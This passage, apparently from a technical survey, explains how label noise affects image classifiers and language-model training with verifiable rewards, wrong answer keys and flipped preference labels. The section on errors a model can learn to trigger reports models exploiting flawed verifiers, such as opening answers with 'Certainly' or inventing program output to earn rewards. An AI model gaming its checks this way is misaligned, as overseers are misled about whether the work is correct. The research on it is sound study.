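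The human errors depended on the individual image as well as its class. Wei and colleagues compared them with artificial errors that matched their rate of confusion between each pair of classes, and found that networks memorised the human errors more readily. An ambiguous photograph of a cat may share features with photographs of dogs, which makes the wrong label "dog" easier to fit than it would be on a typical photograph of a cat.

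The ranking of methods stayed broadly the same. On the labels with 40% errors, standard training reached about 78% accuracy. DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled and guesses new labels for them, reached about 93%. It had also been among the best methods under uniform flips. Correcting the loss with estimated confusion rates gave only about 80%. That correction assumes that the chance of each wrong label is the same for every image in a class, which wasn't true of the workers' errors.

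Other natural errors do less harm than uniform flips. Lu Jiang and colleagues, in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), replaced some training images with mislabelled ones from web searches. This reduced the networks' accuracy much less than the same share of uniform flips did, probably because a wrong search result often resembles what the user searched for. The damage from uniform flips is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage from natural errors at the same rate.

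### Flipped rewards in language-model training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In the terms used so far, the input is a problem and an answer, and the label records whether the answer is right. Verifiers make mistakes, such as rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Researchers imitate these mistakes by flipping rewards.

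If each reward flips with probability η, the error identity holds with accuracy replacing clean error and average reward replacing noisy error. A less accurate model therefore never gets a higher average reward under uniform flips. At η = 0.4, a model with 76% accuracy has an average reward of 0.552, and one with 72% accuracy has 0.544.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares each reward with those of the other answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how flips weaken this signal. Suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate δ₊ and rejects right ones at rate δ₋. Right answers then earn 1 − δ₋ on average and wrong ones δ₊, so the difference is

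J = 1 − δ₊ − δ₋.

When both rates equal η, J is the shrinkage factor 1 − 2η. Dividing the difference by σ, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, gives J/σ.

On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, J/σ is 1/0.30 = 3.3 with clean rewards and 0.6/0.44 = 1.4 at η = 0.2. The signal falls to 41% of its original size because flips reduce J to 60% of its clean value and also make the rewards more varied, which raises σ.

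Rad and colleagues predict that, as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but does not prevent it. In their idealised model, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t² after t steps if the verifier never rejects a right answer, and to 1/t if it sometimes does. They tested this on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight attempts per problem, using a 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives the share it solved at the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

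| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

None of the noisy runs with positive J has equal error rates, so none is strictly RCN, but the run that accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of right ones is close to RCN with η = 0.15. The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because of σ. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is 1.6 if the verifier only rejects right programs and 0.7 if it only accepts wrong ones. The formulas for late training give the opposite order, but the model solved only about 15% of problems in these runs, so they were far from that stage.

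The runs were also too short to show whether training with noise eventually reaches the same accuracy as training without it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this on school-level maths problems with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The accuracy gap remained even when the models wrote many more answers per problem, which should have closed it if noise only slowed learning.

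Many developers penalise a model during training for moving too far from its starting point, which can make the loss of accuracy from flipped labels permanent. Flips weaken the reward but leave this penalty unchanged, much as they weaken only one of the two parts of the logistic loss. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates and adjusts the rewards and their standard deviation, which gained up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in programming.

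### Which flip rates have models tolerated?

In the best-known experiment with a high flip rate, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on 57,000 maths problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5% to 75.9% with clean rewards and to 72.0% with 40% of rewards flipped. Training failed when 50% were flipped. The 75.9% and 72.0% figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so stopping at those points would require clean test labels.

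Model size did not explain noise tolerance. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as robust as the larger one, while Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the Llama model's training collapsed at 30% flips. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise finds that noise tolerance depends on how well a model can do the task before this training, and that correct rewards always work best. In *VIMPO* (2026), flipping 25% of rewards lowered accuracy both for GRPO and for a new method designed to depend less on individual rewards.

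These rates are hard to compare because researchers flip different things. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards of all four answers to a problem together, whereas RCN flips each label independently. They argued that flipping individual rewards would only slow training. However, Gupta and Joshi describe a programming study with the opposite result, in which reversing whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

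GRPO's division by the standard deviation could produce such a difference. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong. With clean rewards, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing. If one reward flips, it is 2.6 standard deviations above the group average, and training makes that wrong answer more likely. At a 10% flip rate, 57% of such groups contain at least one flip. Reversing the whole group gives every answer a reward of 1, so the model again learns nothing. The misleading updates from individual flips average out over many groups, but they make training more erratic. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method that doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation.

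A high score after noisy training also doesn't prove that the model learned from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at least 15 points on MATH-500 when trained with several kinds of broken reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, completely random rewards gave a gain of 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones.

Random rewards correspond to η = 1/2, so the gain must have another source. Researchers disagree about what it is. A detail of the training algorithm may amplify the model's existing habits, or the model may have already seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. Llama and other model families gained little or got worse. Lv and colleagues' run at 50% failed, which indicates that their gains at lower rates did depend on the rewards.

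### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

RCN assumes that the input distribution stays fixed. In RLVR the model writes the answers, so it can learn to produce ones that the verifier scores incorrectly. It can't exploit uniform flips this way, because every answer has the same chance of a wrong reward.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters and separately tested randomly accepting wrong answers and randomly rejecting right ones, at rates of 20% and 50%. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result.

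They then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the larger model learned to begin with it, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean rewards in Gupta and Joshi's figures. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

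The verifier's initial error rate did not predict this. A word that rarely appears at first causes few errors, but training makes it more common, and the error rate rises with it. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the correct number. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, which left the model little to learn from. A rule that rejected correct answers in a common format did much less harm, because the model learned to avoid that format.

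### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key stays the same every time the model attempts the problem, whereas random reward flips vary from one answer to the next. The model can therefore memorise the wrong answer, as an image network memorises a wrong label.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that the effect of a wrong answer key depends on whether the model ever gives that answer. If it never does, every attempt receives a reward of 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake. In ordinary binary classification, by contrast, every flipped label affects the loss.

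Yang and colleagues gave half of the training problems wrong answer keys and tracked how often a 4-billion-parameter model's most common answer was right. At first, this accuracy rose equally on both halves, because skills learned from the problems with right keys also helped on those with wrong keys. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. This order resembles the one seen in image networks, and the researchers used it to repair the keys. If the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and keeps becoming more frequent, their method replaces the key with that answer.

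The model was trained on 800 maths problems, using wrong answer keys that it was unlikely to produce. The table gives its average accuracy on six maths tests, which was 24.8% before training.

| Wrong keys | Standard GRPO | With repaired keys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

Some models memorise wrong labels more than others. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted up to 90% of the answer keys. Llama got worse at new maths problems once half the keys were wrong, but its training reward stayed about the same, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong keys. Qwen models coped better in maths and science, but not on graph puzzles, which rarely appear in training data. Further training on maths texts and worked reasoning let a small Llama model generalise where it had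 failed before, so prior knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than the model family.

Zhu and Kang took wrong answer keys from the model's own mistakes, which are the easiest for it to reproduce. Earlier researchers had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost less than 5% on MATH-500 when trained entirely on such keys. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. After they removed these, training on the remaining 12,769 problems reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 9 points compared with training on clean data. Averaged over several tests, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

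The same pattern held for human errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set that pairs questions with database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original versions were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

The experiments also included a correction that assumes fixed error rates for right and wrong answers. On the maths problems, it was given the true rates, but it did not consistently improve results when 50% of the answer keys were wrong. The rewards were wrong for particular answers to particular problems, which average rates can't identify. Kearns's correction has the same limitation when the flip rate varies between inputs.

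### Flipped preference labels

Experiments on preferences, such as Nishimori and colleagues' tests described earlier, can stay closer to RCN because the training set is fixed and each comparison has a binary label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the corrected loss as a "robust" method for such training. It estimates that most real annotation noise lies between 5% and 20%, well below the highest rates in these experiments.

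Sometimes a trained reward model replaces the human annotator. Lv and colleagues trained language models with reward models that agreed with human judgements 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o on 200 questions, the 85% version had a net advantage of only 4% over the 75% version, but the 65% version was much worse. A reward model's errors aren't uniform flips, because it may consistently give higher scores to certain kinds of answer.

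In the simulation from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, each response has a true score, and the better one wins a comparison with a probability that depends on the difference in scores, so even some clean labels favour the lower-scoring response. The experimenters then reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels, and the relative error of their method's estimates was 0.285, 0.398 and 0.612, respectively.

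Uniform flips change vote shares most in the clearest comparisons. If 95% of people prefer one response, flipping labels at η = 0.2 reduces that response's share of votes to 77%, while a 55% majority only falls to 53%. Careless clicks might follow this pattern, but errors of judgement are more likely when two responses are nearly equal in quality.
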